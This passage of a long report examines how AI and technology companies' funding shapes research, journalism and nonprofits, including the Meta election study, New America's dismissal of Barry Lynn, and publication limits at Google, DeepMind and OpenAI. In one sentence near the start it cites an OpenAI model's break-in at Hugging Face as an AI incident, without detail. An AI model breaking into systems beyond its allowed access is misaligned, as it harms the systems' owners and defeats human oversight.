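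Such favours carry little risk when there are many similar things to recommend. An editor could swap one decent fund for another without readers noticing, and a podcast host with 20 good candidates for an interview could choose a sponsor's employee. Favouring a sponsor's chatbot over a competitor's would be riskier, because listeners can try both. A researcher looking for Google's influence on a podcast should therefore start with the guest list, but could still miss a bias towards the AI industry as a whole.

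OpenAI's grants to newsrooms are more like car advertising, because the newsrooms also cover the company that pays them. Researchers could repeat the recall study with AI incidents, such as the OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, and compare coverage in newsrooms with and without OpenAI's money. They could also test whether newsrooms that host Tarbell fellows run more stories about such incidents than similar newsrooms do. But Beattie and colleagues had 15 years of recalls from many manufacturers, and a handful of incidents at three or four AI companies would be too few to detect a modest effect.

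The findings on nonprofits apply best to AI. Bertrand and colleagues found stronger effects on contentious rules and in industries that a few companies dominate, and AI fits both descriptions. A study of groups funded by the OpenAI Foundation or the Future of Life Institute should count how often they comment on AI rules as well as check whose side they take, because the money may mainly affect whether they comment. Donations seemed to have less effect on whether research and policy nonprofits commented, which is slightly reassuring about think tanks, though that result is barely statistically significant.

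But the tax records behind these findings leave out direct gifts from companies and personal gifts from executives. They would not show Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action or Greg Brockman's to Leading the Future. Those two groups also exist to campaign, so their donors have little need to change the groups' positions and are mostly paying for more campaigning.

The energy study is the least informative about AI, and a similar study of AI evaluators would have the same comparison problem. An evaluator that studies catastrophic risks will write gloomier reports than one that measures progress in mathematics, even if they share a funder. The evaluators also depend on donors in a different way from the MIT centre, whose 45% came from a whole industry. Epoch AI relies mainly on one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, but rarely has to judge it because Coefficient Giving is not an AI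 company.

In the magazine study, the most dependent publication got 28% of its advertising revenue from an entire industry. TBPN now depends entirely on one company, OpenAI, which puts it far outside the study's range.

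## How far does industry money reach into academic research on AI and social media?

Academics who want to know what Facebook's algorithm shows people usually need Meta, which owns Facebook, to supply the data or run the experiment. Heiss and Freiling (2026), in *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research*, see no direct equivalent to this dependence in other industries, where academics can often generate their own data. A nutritionist, for example, can buy a company's food and test it.

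Technology companies also give academics grants and fellowships, lend them computing power, hire them for a few years and let company staff write papers with them. A grant for a specific paper is the easiest of these ties to count, because authors usually thank whoever paid for the work. They are less likely to mention last year's grant for a different project, or a company job that ended two years ago.

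Researchers often leave even grants undisclosed. Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted more than a thousand people on Meta's research blog who had received its grants or fellowships, but found only 472 publications by outside academics that acknowledged Meta's funding. A thousand funded researchers would normally publish far more than 472 papers. Some researchers thanked a company for funding and then declared that they had no competing interests. Bak-Coleman and colleagues guess that many researchers consider these ties irrelevant to their work, and they don't suspect deceit.

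Relying on a company for data can also stop research before it produces a paper. Many of the professors interviewed for Bloomberg's *If You're a Facebook User, You're a Research Subject* said that academics end up proposing projects Facebook is unlikely to object to, though the professors knew of no case in which it had blocked a publication. In 2021 a Princeton team waited months for Facebook's approval and then gave up because of the contract terms, according to Input's *Facebook's restrictive research rules sent a Princeton study packing*.

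### Company funding at AI conferences

AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) measured company funding of research at ten leading AI conferences, using about 50,000 papers in Scopus, a large database of academic publications. Scopus takes funders' names mainly from the acknowledgements. The researchers checked the most common names by hand to identify companies, then used software to search for variants of those companies' names among the rest. Although the title refers to Big Tech, they counted any funder that was neither public nor nonprofit, including smaller companies.

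In 1998, 0.6% of the papers acknowledged company funding. The share reached 4% in 2016 and 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Company-funded papers from 2018 to 2022 also received more citations than the others.

| Funding acknowledged | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Only from public or nonprofit bodies | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
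| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% of those with other funding. That comparison is unfair because a company-funded paper needed 570 citations to count as high-impact, while a paper with other funding needed 893. They based the cut-offs on the h5-index, the largest number h for which a group has h papers with at least h citations each. A bigger group tends to have a higher h5-index, and therefore a higher cut-off. The medians in the table don't have this problem.

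The link between funding and citations is also weaker than the paper suggests. Gnewuch and Ruas found a correlation of 0.133 and took this to mean that funding type accounts for 13.3% of the variation in citations. The correct figure is the square of the correlation:

0.133² ≈ 0.018,

or less than 2%. Their title also calls company-funded research more "insular". Such papers do cite each other more than average, by about two percentage points, but by the same measure the other two groups favour their own kind even more.

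Company-funded papers might get more citations for innocent reasons. Companies may support researchers who are already well known, or pay for tools that many researchers use. For example, researchers cite Meta's paper on PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building AI models, whenever they credit the toolkit.

The 9% figure almost certainly understates the industry's presence. It leaves out companies whose funding authors forgot to mention, and many gifts of computing power, data or model access. It can also miss papers by company employees, because a Google employee may not list Google as a funder when the company paid for the work through a salary. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, was missing from the version of Scopus that the researchers used. When they couldn't tell whether a funder was a company, they did not count it as one.

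The data also end in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. Gnewuch and Ruas suspect that the decline after 2020 partly reflects companies publishing elsewhere. Meta, for example, released the technical report on its LLaMA model without going through a conference. If they are right, companies could be gaining influence over the field while their share of conference papers falls.

### Half of the leading papers on social media

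*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* counted far more kinds of tie. It covered 295 papers on social media in Science, Nature, PNAS and four related journals. The researchers checked whether each of the 1,210 authors had received funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, worked for one of them, or written papers with their staff. They counted a paper as tied to industry if at least one author had such a link within the period that the journal's competing-interest rules cover (three to five years).

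By that definition, 49% of the papers had a tie to industry. Readers could find a tie in the text of only 20%, and only 13% had a statement declaring a competing interest. Among the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

This 49% and the 9% for AI conferences measure different things. Gnewuch and Ruas looked for company money behind a particular paper, whereas the social media study looked for any recent tie among its authors. A paper about Twitter could count because one of its five authors had a Google grant for something else. Only 21% of the individual authors had ties, but if they were spread at random, a team of three would include at least one of them about half the time:

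1 − 0.79³ ≈ 0.51.

The ties are concentrated among a few people. The top 10% of authors account for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration, and authors with six or more papers in the sample almost always had a tie. People with ties also often edit and review other researchers' work. Of the 80 academics who edited these papers, 34% had ties, as did 30% of the 82 reviewers who agreed to be named. From these figures, the researchers estimate that about 80% of the papers had a tie among their authors, editors or reviewers. This estimate is less certain than the 49%, because it assumes that anonymous reviewers have ties as often as the few named ones.

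#### What the tied researchers study

The study also sorted the papers into five topics based on the sources they cited. Papers with industry ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation, including experiments with false headlines. They were rare in research on platform dynamics, which deals more with how networks are structured and how information moves through them. In the other three topics (mental health, political behaviour and the analysis of social networks), the proportion was about as expected.

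That pattern would suit a company that preferred people to blame users rather than its product. But researchers who like running experiments may be more willing to work with companies, which can run large ones. The study can't show whether the companies changed what academics wanted to study or chose academics who already had suitable interests. It also can't show why papers with industry ties received, on average, about twice as much attention as the rest.

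A difference in topics or citations does not prove that anyone altered a result. To show that, researchers would have to compare studies with industry ties to studies without them on the same question, as Bero and colleagues did with trials of rival statins. The social media study did not compare findings within a topic, and Gnewuch and Ruas did not compare findings at all.

The study also covers only seven prestigious journals, so the share may be different elsewhere. Its count of ties is probably too low, because it relied on public records, which showed only 14% of the years of company funding found on editors' CVs. The researchers have not released their data, to protect the people in it, so the 49% is harder for others to check. They also disclose ties of their own. Two of the four belong to a University of Washington centre that has received money and computing credits from Microsoft.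 One of these two was named on a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018 but received none of the money.

### The comparison with tobacco

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, started much of this argument about AI. It compared technology companies' funding of universities with tobacco companies' funding. According to Gnewuch and Ruas, it found that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social effects in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company.

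The main objection to the tobacco comparison is that AI is quite different from cigarettes. Tobacco companies concealed the harms of a deadly product for decades and paid for research that pointed to other causes of lung cancer, such as asbestos. AI has real uses, and companies fund a lot of academic work to improve it. A university that refused all their money would lose tools and data that its researchers need.

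This is a good reason not to ban such funding, but it doesn't show that the funding is harmless. Drug companies also sell useful products, and the studies they sponsor still tend to reach more favourable conclusions. AI companies are more like drug companies than tobacco companies, because their products have benefits that must be weighed against the risks.

The evidence about tobacco is also much stronger. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite research that found tobacco-funded scientists were less likely than others to link second-hand smoke to lung cancer. Nobody has used the two counts of industry ties described here to show a comparable difference in findings.

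In one respect, though, social media companies have more power over research than tobacco companies had. Doctors could follow smokers for decades without a cigarette maker's permission. One academic told the Financial Times that Facebook was trying to block research on its platform "quite systematically" and compared this to Big Tobacco.

### Facebook's study of the 2020 election

Meta has also let academics in, on terms that it designed to answer such criticism. In August 2020, when the company was still called Facebook, it announced a joint study of how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US election. Facebook (2020) made several promises:

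- It would not pay the 17 outside academics.
- The team would write down its hypotheses and planned analyses in advance, which is called pre-registration, and release them with the results.
- Facebook could review papers to remove confidential or personal information, but could not reject them.
- Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, would observe the project and publish his own account of it.

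Every paper had an outside academic as its lead author, and the academics had the final say over how to interpret the results. Two of them, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, picked the other 15. Both already chaired committees at Social Science One, an organisation that arranges for academics to use Facebook's data.

The first four papers came out in July 2023. In one experiment, some users got a feed with the newest posts first, while others kept the ordinary feed, ordered by an algorithm. In another, 23,000 users stopped seeing posts that others had reshared. These changes greatly altered what people saw but had no measurable effect on their political attitudes. Andrew Guess, who led both papers, said there was "limited evidence" of such effects, according to Princeton University (2023).

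Clegg (2023), Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that the results added to research showing little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful polarisation. Wagner, the journal Science and some of the academics objected that Meta was overstating the findings, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Meta also asked Science to add a question mark to "Wired to Split", its headline for the papers, but the journal refused.

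#### Independence by permission

Wagner watched about 350 online meetings, held 41 interviews with members of the project, and also spoke to research funders and academic experts. In *Science*, he judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and argued that it should not be a model for future projects. He explained why in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

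Only Meta's staff could work with the raw data on individual users, so the academics checked the staff's code and watched some of the analysis on a shared screen. Meta could refuse requests on legal or privacy grounds. It also didn't let the academics invent new features to test, such as a change that might reduce polarisation.

The academics could also miss things because they didn't know what to ask for. One team asked for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta refused. After Science had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that some network data would have been available, because another team in the project was using it. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had withheld information or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

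Meta's researchers also recommended finishing the experiments first, and told Wagner they expected these to show the smallest effects. This order helped produce a first round of headlines that suited Meta. But the academics agreed to it, and experiments are quicker to analyse than studies that combine several kinds of data.

Clegg had claimed that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". Wagner's account largely supports the claim of intellectual independence, since the academics chose the methods and wrote what they thought. But it contradicts the claim of full operational independence, because they needed the company's staff to handle the data.

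#### The emergency changes

The hardest test of the project came a year later, when Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. The experiment with the newest-first feed ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, so its comparison group had the ordinary algorithm at the start and a stricter one later. The experiment's paper did not report this.

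The original paper found that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the newest-first feed. Bagchi and colleagues used a different Meta dataset and found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after 3 November. They concluded that the emergency changes might explain a considerable part of the original result.

A rough calculation suggests how large a part. The experiment lasted 91 days, and the fall could have affected the last 51. If the changes caused all of it, they reduced the algorithmic feed's average share of untrustworthy content to

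(40 + 51 × 0.76) / 91 ≈ 0.87

of what it would have been. Without them, the gap between the two feeds would have been

1 − 0.591 / 0.87 ≈ 0.32,

or about 32% instead of 41%. This assumes that the changes did not affect the newest-first feed and that both teams' measures of untrustworthy content are comparable, which is only roughly true. On these assumptions, the ordinary algorithm would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the newest-first feed, but by a smaller margin. The calculation says nothing about polarisation. The experiment can't show whether the everyday algorithm affects people's attitudes, because users did not have that algorithm for much of it.

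The academic authors replied that they had compared the newest-first feed with the algorithm Facebook used at the time, and that their main conclusions stood. Their paper had already warned that a different algorithm might have given different results. Meta said it had been open about the emergency measures. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that Wagner told Science that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the research team had not discussed them much. Science published an editorial, Thorp and Vinson's *Context matters in social media* (2024), to alert readers to the problem. Holden Thorp, the journal's editor, said no correction was warranted.

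Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the changes to a factory fitting air filters only while someone measures its pollution. They also call the measures "secret", which is too strong if Facebook had announced them, though the public still doesn't know exactly when most of the 63 were in place or what effects they had. There is no evidence that Meta made the changes to influence the study, and it had an obvious reason to act because false claims about the election were spreading. But twelve of the paper's authors worked for Meta, and neither they nor their academic coauthors made sure that readers knew about the changes. Readers could therefore be misled even if Meta kept its promise not to block findings.

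#### The limits of pre-registration

Pre-registration committed the researchers to a plan, but it did not prevent this problem because it did not stop Meta from changing its algorithm. The researchers could also still change their plans, and one of the papers disclosed about three dozen departures, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues. Many such changes are harmless, and the disclosure at least let readers see them.

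Bak-Coleman and colleagues also object to how the project dealt with a borderline result. In an experiment where people stopped using Facebook before the election, votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6%. The p-value, which measures how easily chance could produce such a result, was 0.015. It rose to 0.076, above the usual limit of 0.05, after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested. Meta had once accepted a limit of 0.1 in its own research on the benefits of its platforms. The adjustment was sound practice, since anyone who tests many outcomes will find a few differences by chance. But if Meta applies a looser standard to benefits than to harms, its research as a whole will make its products look better than they are.

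Unpublished results are harder to judge. Clegg expected 16 papers, but Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* listed only six in its May 2025 update. Meta may not be responsible for the delay, because the academics lead the papers and the first four took two years longer than Facebook had hoped. But Facebook promised to release each plan only when the results came out, so outsiders can't use them to find out what is missing.

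Meta had no part in the study by Bagchi and colleagues, but they still depended on Meta for their data, and the dataset they used has not been updated since 2022. Before the 2024 election, Senator Ed Markey wrote to Meta complaining that it was not repeating the 2020 project and had closed a tool that researchers relied on. Meta's promise not to block findings had applied only to the 2020 project, and the company had no obligation to run another.

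## Where has influence or self-censorship been documented in AI?

Comparing sponsored work with other work can reveal a bias across hundreds of papers, but showing that a company pressured a particular person takes an email, a contract or a witness. Such evidence exists for a few technology companies, and more of it concerns their own employees than the outsiders they fund.

The best evidence is a document or an admission, because the people involved can't easily dispute it. Next is testimony from a named witness, who has a reputation to lose but may also have a grudge or a new job at a competitor. Anonymous testimony is weaker, since readers can't judge the witness's motives and have to trust the reporter. Timing is the weakest evidence, because a critic who loses a job soon after annoying a donor might have lost it anyway.

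The evidence is often stronger for some claims in a dispute than for others. For example, an email may prove that a manager worried about a donor but not that the worry led to a dismissal.

### Barry Lynn and New America

The best-known case involving an outside recipient of industry funding concerns Google's power over online search rather than AI. Barry Lynn ran Open Markets, a team that studied monopolies at New America, a Washington think tank. In June 2017 the European Union fined Google $2.7 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and Open Markets published a 150-word statement applauding the fine. The Intercept (2017) reported that Google and the family foundation of Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, had given New America $21 million over the years. Schmidt had also chaired New America's board.

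The statement disappeared from New America's website and came back a few hours later. Within days Anne-Marie Slaughter, the think tank's chief executive, told Lynn that his team would have to leave. She dismissed him on 30 August, the day the New York Times published his side of the story.

New America's spokesperson responded that donors have "no influence or control over the research design, methodology, analysis or findings" of its projects (quoted in Bruckner, 2017, *How funder pressures can torpedo the credibility of research*). This independence disclaimer could be true even if Google had demanded Lynn's dismissal, because it does not cover press releases or whom New America employs.

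#### What the emails prove

Slaughter had worried about Google's money a year earlier, in 2016, when Lynn's team organised a conference on monopolies at which Senator Elizabeth Warren was to speak. She wrote to Lynn that New America was "trying to expand our relationship with Google" and told him to think about how he was putting other people's funding at risk. She wanted talking points for a meeting with Google's chief lobbyist. Lynn replied that his team did not normally warn companies about its events, and that the conference's co-sponsor had invited Google employees to join a panel. New America later released some of Slaughter's emails but not Lynn's replies, which The Intercept obtained.

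In an essay that Bruckner quotes, Slaughter also admitted that she had wanted to tell Google about the 2017 statement before it came out. She denied ever censoring anything. *Has the New America Foundation Lost its Way?* (Cohen, 2018) describes a recording of a staff meeting in which she said that courtesy to donors required a "heads-up" if something really bad was coming. So there is evidence of the highest grade that she pressed a critic of Google to consider what his work might cost, and that she thought donors deserved a warning.

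The evidence that Google caused the dismissal is weaker. Lynn said that Schmidt had complained to Slaughter, and Lynn told Slaughter in an email at the time that he understood Google's reaction to be the reason his team had to leave. In Axios' *Researcher parts ways with Google-funded think tank* (2017), his colleague Sarah Miller said that Schmidt had threatened to withdraw all his funding unless the team left. But by her account Schmidt said this to Slaughter, who told Lynn, so Miller had no direct knowledge of it.

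Google denied that Schmidt had made any threat or had any part in the decision, and said its 2017 funding had not changed. Jonathan Soros, New America's co-chair, told staff that neither Google nor Schmidt had tried to interfere with Lynn's criticism, according to the Benton Institute's *New America Chair Says Google Didn’t Prompt Critic’s Ouster*. In *New America's Response to the New York Times*, Slaughter (2017) called the implication that Google had lobbied for the dismissal "absolutely false". She blamed Lynn's refusal to meet New America's standards of openness and collegiality, and pointed out that Google had known his team's views for years. A consultant later interviewed nearly 40 people connected with New America and found that most of the employees interviewed did not blame funder pressure.

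Slaughter may well have been sincere in faulting Lynn for not giving notice of his work. But that reason is hard to separate from the money, because in both incidents she wanted notice partly to prepare a donor.

New America did not depend on Google to survive. Spread evenly over its 18 years, the $21 million comes to about $1.2 million a year, or 3% of its 2016 revenue. But it was forecasting an $11 million fall in net assets for 2017. Its programmes also raised money separately, so Lynn's criticism of Google could cost uninvolved colleagues funding.

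Cohen recounts a less famous incident with better evidence. The head of Sakti3, a battery company, called Slaughter to suggest funding New America and complained about a story one of its fellows was reporting. Slaughter passed the complaint to the fellow's editor and later apologised to him for interfering.

### Other people who take outside money

METR made the clearest admission of self-censorship among groups that work on AI when it acknowledged holding back some of its weaker criticisms of AI companies. Epoch AI has also admitted that its contract let OpenAI keep its funding of FrontierMath secret, though the secrecy did not extend to any findings.

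There is less evidence about academics. Stanford Politics (2020) reported that Mohamed Abdalla, who compared technology companies' funding of universities with tobacco companies' funding of them, was told as a doctoral student "not to push" criticism of Big Tech. A supervisor might give that advice to protect a student's career, without any company asking for it, but the student would still learn to keep quiet.

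No similar document or witness has emerged from the AI podcasts. The only evidence against TBPN is OpenAI's ownership and a few of the hosts' remarks, and it is no stronger than an inference from timing. Some nonprofit leaders saw OpenAI's subpoenas as intimidation, but none has publicly admitted to dropping a criticism because of them.

The evidence against groups that warn about AI is also limited. Sabine Hossenfelder has said under her own name that a lobbying group offered her a finished script, but she refused the offer and did not name the group.

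There seems to be no survey of what people funded by AI companies, or by the companies' critics, avoid saying. CAAD's *Independent tech researchers are under pressure* summarises a 2025 report which found that most independent technology researchers face steep obstacles, such as a lack of funding and data. Being unable to get data is a different problem from self-censorship.

Researchers in other fields have admitted to self-censorship in surveys. In Joanna Kempner's survey of researchers caught up in a political controversy, almost a quarter had dropped sensitive studies or reframed them to avoid stigmatised groups, according to Medical Xpress (2008). One interviewee said, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk.'" In a survey of US academics early in President Trump's second term, a fifth said they were not studying certain topics, according to Times Higher Education. These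 percentages should not be applied to AI, because the researchers faced open hostility from politicians, while a podcast host who hopes for another year of sponsorship faces gentler pressure.

### Google's review of "sensitive topics"

A company has much more control over its own researchers, because it pays their salaries and can refuse to let them publish. Companies rarely promise them independence, although Google said on its website that its scientists had "substantial" freedom.

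In 2020 Google began asking its researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on certain subjects. Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), which reprints a Reuters investigation, lists face analysis, the oil industry, China, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services among the subjects. Google added this review to its existing check of papers for trade secrets.

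Reuters reported three papers whose authors had come under pressure to avoid showing Google's technology in a bad light.

| Subject of the paper | Before review | As published | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that recommends content, as YouTube does | Warned of disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation | Says such software can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content" and does not mention Google's products | A draft and internal messages |
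| AI that understands foreign languages | Referred to mistakes by Google Translate | Says the authors used Google Translate and, separately, that they fixed inaccurate translations | An anonymous source |
| AI that reveals personal data and copyrighted text | Explained how this could break copyright or European privacy law | Keeps the finding but omits the legal risks | An anonymous source, with internal messages about the review |

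The first case is the best documented. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added in the same message that they should not hide from the real challenges. The edits changed the paper's substance as well as its tone. The draft stated that recommendation software can spread disinformation, while the published version stated that it can spread accurate information. Both statements are true, but the first would have been much more useful to a regulator.

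The other two edits also removed material that a customer or a lawyer could have used against Google. Some of this may have been justified, since computer scientists are not usually experts in European privacy law, and an editor with no stake in Google might have cut the same passage. Margaret Mitchell, who helped lead Google's AI ethics team, said that blocking papers for reasons unrelated to quality would be "a serious problem of censorship". Google declined to comment to Reuters.

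#### Timnit Gebru's exit

Timnit Gebru, who led the ethics team with Mitchell, left Google in December 2020. She had written a paper arguing that AI that mimics human language could disadvantage marginalised groups. She says Google ordered her not to publish it and fired her when she questioned the order. Google says she offered to resign, and that it accepted and sped up her departure.

Jeff Dean, the Google executive responsible for research, said that the paper dwelt on potential harms without discussing work under way to reduce them. His statement confirms the part of her account that says Google objected to the paper's content, but it does not establish that the company wanted to protect its products. Peer reviewers often tell authors to discuss contrary work, but they have no power over the author's employment. She and Google still disagree about whether she resigned or was fired. Reuters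 could not establish whether her paper had gone through the "sensitive topics" review.

### Google DeepMind's publication rules

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google's main AI laboratory, DeepMind, had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that the new rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals.

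The scientists said the aim was to protect DeepMind's lead over its competitors. That is an ordinary commercial motive, and an embargo on new methods hides no harm from the public. But former researchers also said the laboratory had held back work showing Google's models performing worse, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Protecting trade secrets would not explain that, because a poor score does not help a competitor copy a model.

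They said DeepMind had also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Publishing that work would have helped DeepMind look better than a competitor, so it may have held the work back to avoid quarrels. All of this evidence comes from seven anonymous people. Seven are harder to dismiss than one, but readers can't tell whether they knew about the same papers or different ones.

### OpenAI's economists

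OpenAI has a team of economists who study how AI affects work. In December 2025 Wired reported that the company had become more guarded about publishing the team's negative findings, such as data on jobs that AI might replace, and that at least two of the economists had left (summarised in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*). One of them, Tom Cunningham, now works at METR. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

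Cunningham's message is better evidence than the rest of Wired's report, because he wrote it under his own name for people who knew the facts. But he did not publish it, and Wired learned of its contents from anonymous sources. Those sources are also the only evidence that OpenAI held back particular findings. After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should build solutions to the problems AI causes as well as raise them. That is a reasonable goal for a company, but it does not explain why publishing a finding about lost jobs would interfere with it.

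The team's manager, Aaron Chatterji, reports to Chris Lehane, as the TBPN hosts do. Under Chatterji, the team reported that AI saves the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. That figure may be correct, but if OpenAI is more willing to publish figures like it than estimates of job losses, its published research will make AI look better for workers than the team's own evidence suggests.

Other former employees have described similar limits on publishing. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's policy research, said in 2024 that he was leaving because the constraints had "become too much". He said OpenAI was so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he could not write about everything he thought important. He blamed the amount of review rather than an order to hide anything. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that there had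 been a "chilling effect" on publishing research about the risks of advanced AI. OpenAI did not respond to that claim. The two men left separately and describe much the same thing, though neither has produced supporting documents.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

The strongest evidence about OpenAI concerns former employees. In May 2024 Vox revealed an agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. It banned them from ever criticising the company and from acknowledging that the agreement existed, as Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* recounts. Employees who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Vox estimated that this equity was probably worth millions of dollars, according to Nordot.

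Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed that the contracts had threatened people's equity. He said OpenAI had never taken any back, that he had not known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. OpenAI then changed its exit contract and promised to release former employees from the ban. The evidence that the agreements existed includes both documents and an admission, making it the strongest for any case described here.

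Altman's claim that he did not know is disputed. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that he and other executives had signed documents that gave the company power over former employees' equity. His signature is not conclusive, because a busy executive may sign papers without reading them closely. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, stated in a court declaration that Altman "had directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge", according to Fortune (2025). However, Markov now works for Anthropic, a competitor, and filed the declaration in support of Elon Musk's side of a lawsuit.

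Agreements like these can also make an independence disclaimer misleading. Former OpenAI employees go on to work for evaluators, nonprofits and campaign groups. Before the change, one of them could have truthfully said that OpenAI paid them nothing and had no say in their work, even though a contract they could not mention barred them from criticising the company.

### New cases in autumn 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI did not say what the information was or who received it.

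OpenAI has admitted the dismissals, but there is no good evidence that it was trying to suppress a finding. Any company might dismiss staff who passed on its secrets, and some secrets about AI models could help criminals. The case could still make other employees more cautious. Outside evaluators can learn a lot from a company's own researchers, and a researcher who has just seen three colleagues lose their jobs may decide not to answer a question even if the rules allow it.

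Two days later, news broke that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned. He told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the company's "culture is broken". In the passages quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson objects that OpenAI finds problems by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. Robinson does not allege in those passages that managers rewrote his reports, an allegation that would have been important from someone with such a good view of how OpenAI describes its own risks.

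Robinson made his case in an essay in The Atlantic as he left. Under the exit agreement that OpenAI used until 2024, an employee who published such an essay could have lost a large amount of money.

### Why silence leaves little trace

Self-censorship usually leaves no evidence for a reporter to find. Google's managers left messages about the paper on recommendations because the researchers had already written the awkward passage. If the researchers had guessed what the managers would want and left the passage out of the first draft, there would have been no message and no earlier version to compare. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that many forms of industry influence on research involve no fraud or open breach of scientific norms, which helps companies avoid public censure.

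The people who know most also have reasons not to talk. New America's severance deals included non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms, which few departing employees could afford to refuse. A podcast host who admitted to going easy on a sponsor would damage the show as well as the sponsorship. Most of the named witnesses in these cases had already left or were leaving when they spoke, and had less to lose.

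A small number of known cases is compatible with very different rates of self-censorship. Suppose AI companies fund 1,000 people. If 100 of them drop a criticism to protect their funding and 2% of those cases become public, we will know of two. If only 10 people do it but 20% of cases become public, we will also know of two. Knowing of two cases therefore doesn't justify assuming either the higher or the lower rate.

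Researchers could better estimate how common self-censorship is with a list experiment, which doesn't require anyone to admit to it directly. Half the respondents see four harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus a fifth, such as "I have left out a criticism because of a funder". If the first group averages 1.8 and the second 2.0, about 20% of respondents have left out a criticism because of a funder, but researchers can't tell which ones.

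The method needs a lot of people. The roughly 200 nonprofits that received grants from the OpenAI Foundation in December 2025 would give two groups of 100. If individual answers have a standard deviation of about 1, the standard error of the difference is

√(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 0.14,

or 14 percentage points. An estimate of 20% could then easily come from a true rate of zero. A useful survey would need several thousand respondents, so it would have to combine recipients of many funders.

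### Unwelcome findings that came out anyway

Companies have also allowed damaging research to be published. Google's paper on AI that reveals personal data was published without its passage on legal issues, but it still reported that a model could reproduce a page of a Harry Potter book and people's private details. The paper came out after more than 100 emails between its authors and the reviewers, in the same month that Gebru left. Dean said that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year, but we can't tell from this total how many critical papers never appeared or what reviewers removed from the rest.

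Outside evaluators are better examples, because readers can see what happened to them after they published their findings. OpenAI and Anthropic both let METR publish embarrassing findings in 2026, and neither cut off its access. METR later assessed OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents and parts of Anthropic's August risk report.

Some people paid by groups that warn about AI, such as Hank Green and several of Tarbell's fellows, have been just as free to disagree with their funders.

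Even New America showed some tolerance of criticism. It paid for Franklin Foer to write a book about the threat from big technology companies. Foer says he later heard that its chief fundraiser had worried at a meeting about Google's reaction and tried to distance New America from the book. New America says that people at the meeting remember it differently and that it promoted the book heavily. Lynn had criticised monopolies there for more than ten years while Google and Schmidt gave it millions. But Slaughter told him to leave days after he issued a statement praising a fine on Google itself.

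## Does disclosure protect audiences, and which safeguards do more?

Listeners rarely find out that a host dropped a criticism to please a sponsor. If they know who the sponsor is, they can at least be on their guard, and most rules about paid speech rely on this. But disclosure protects listeners only if they notice it, they adjust by roughly the right amount, and it doesn't make the speaker behave worse. Experiments have found that each of these conditions can fail.

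### Labels that readers miss

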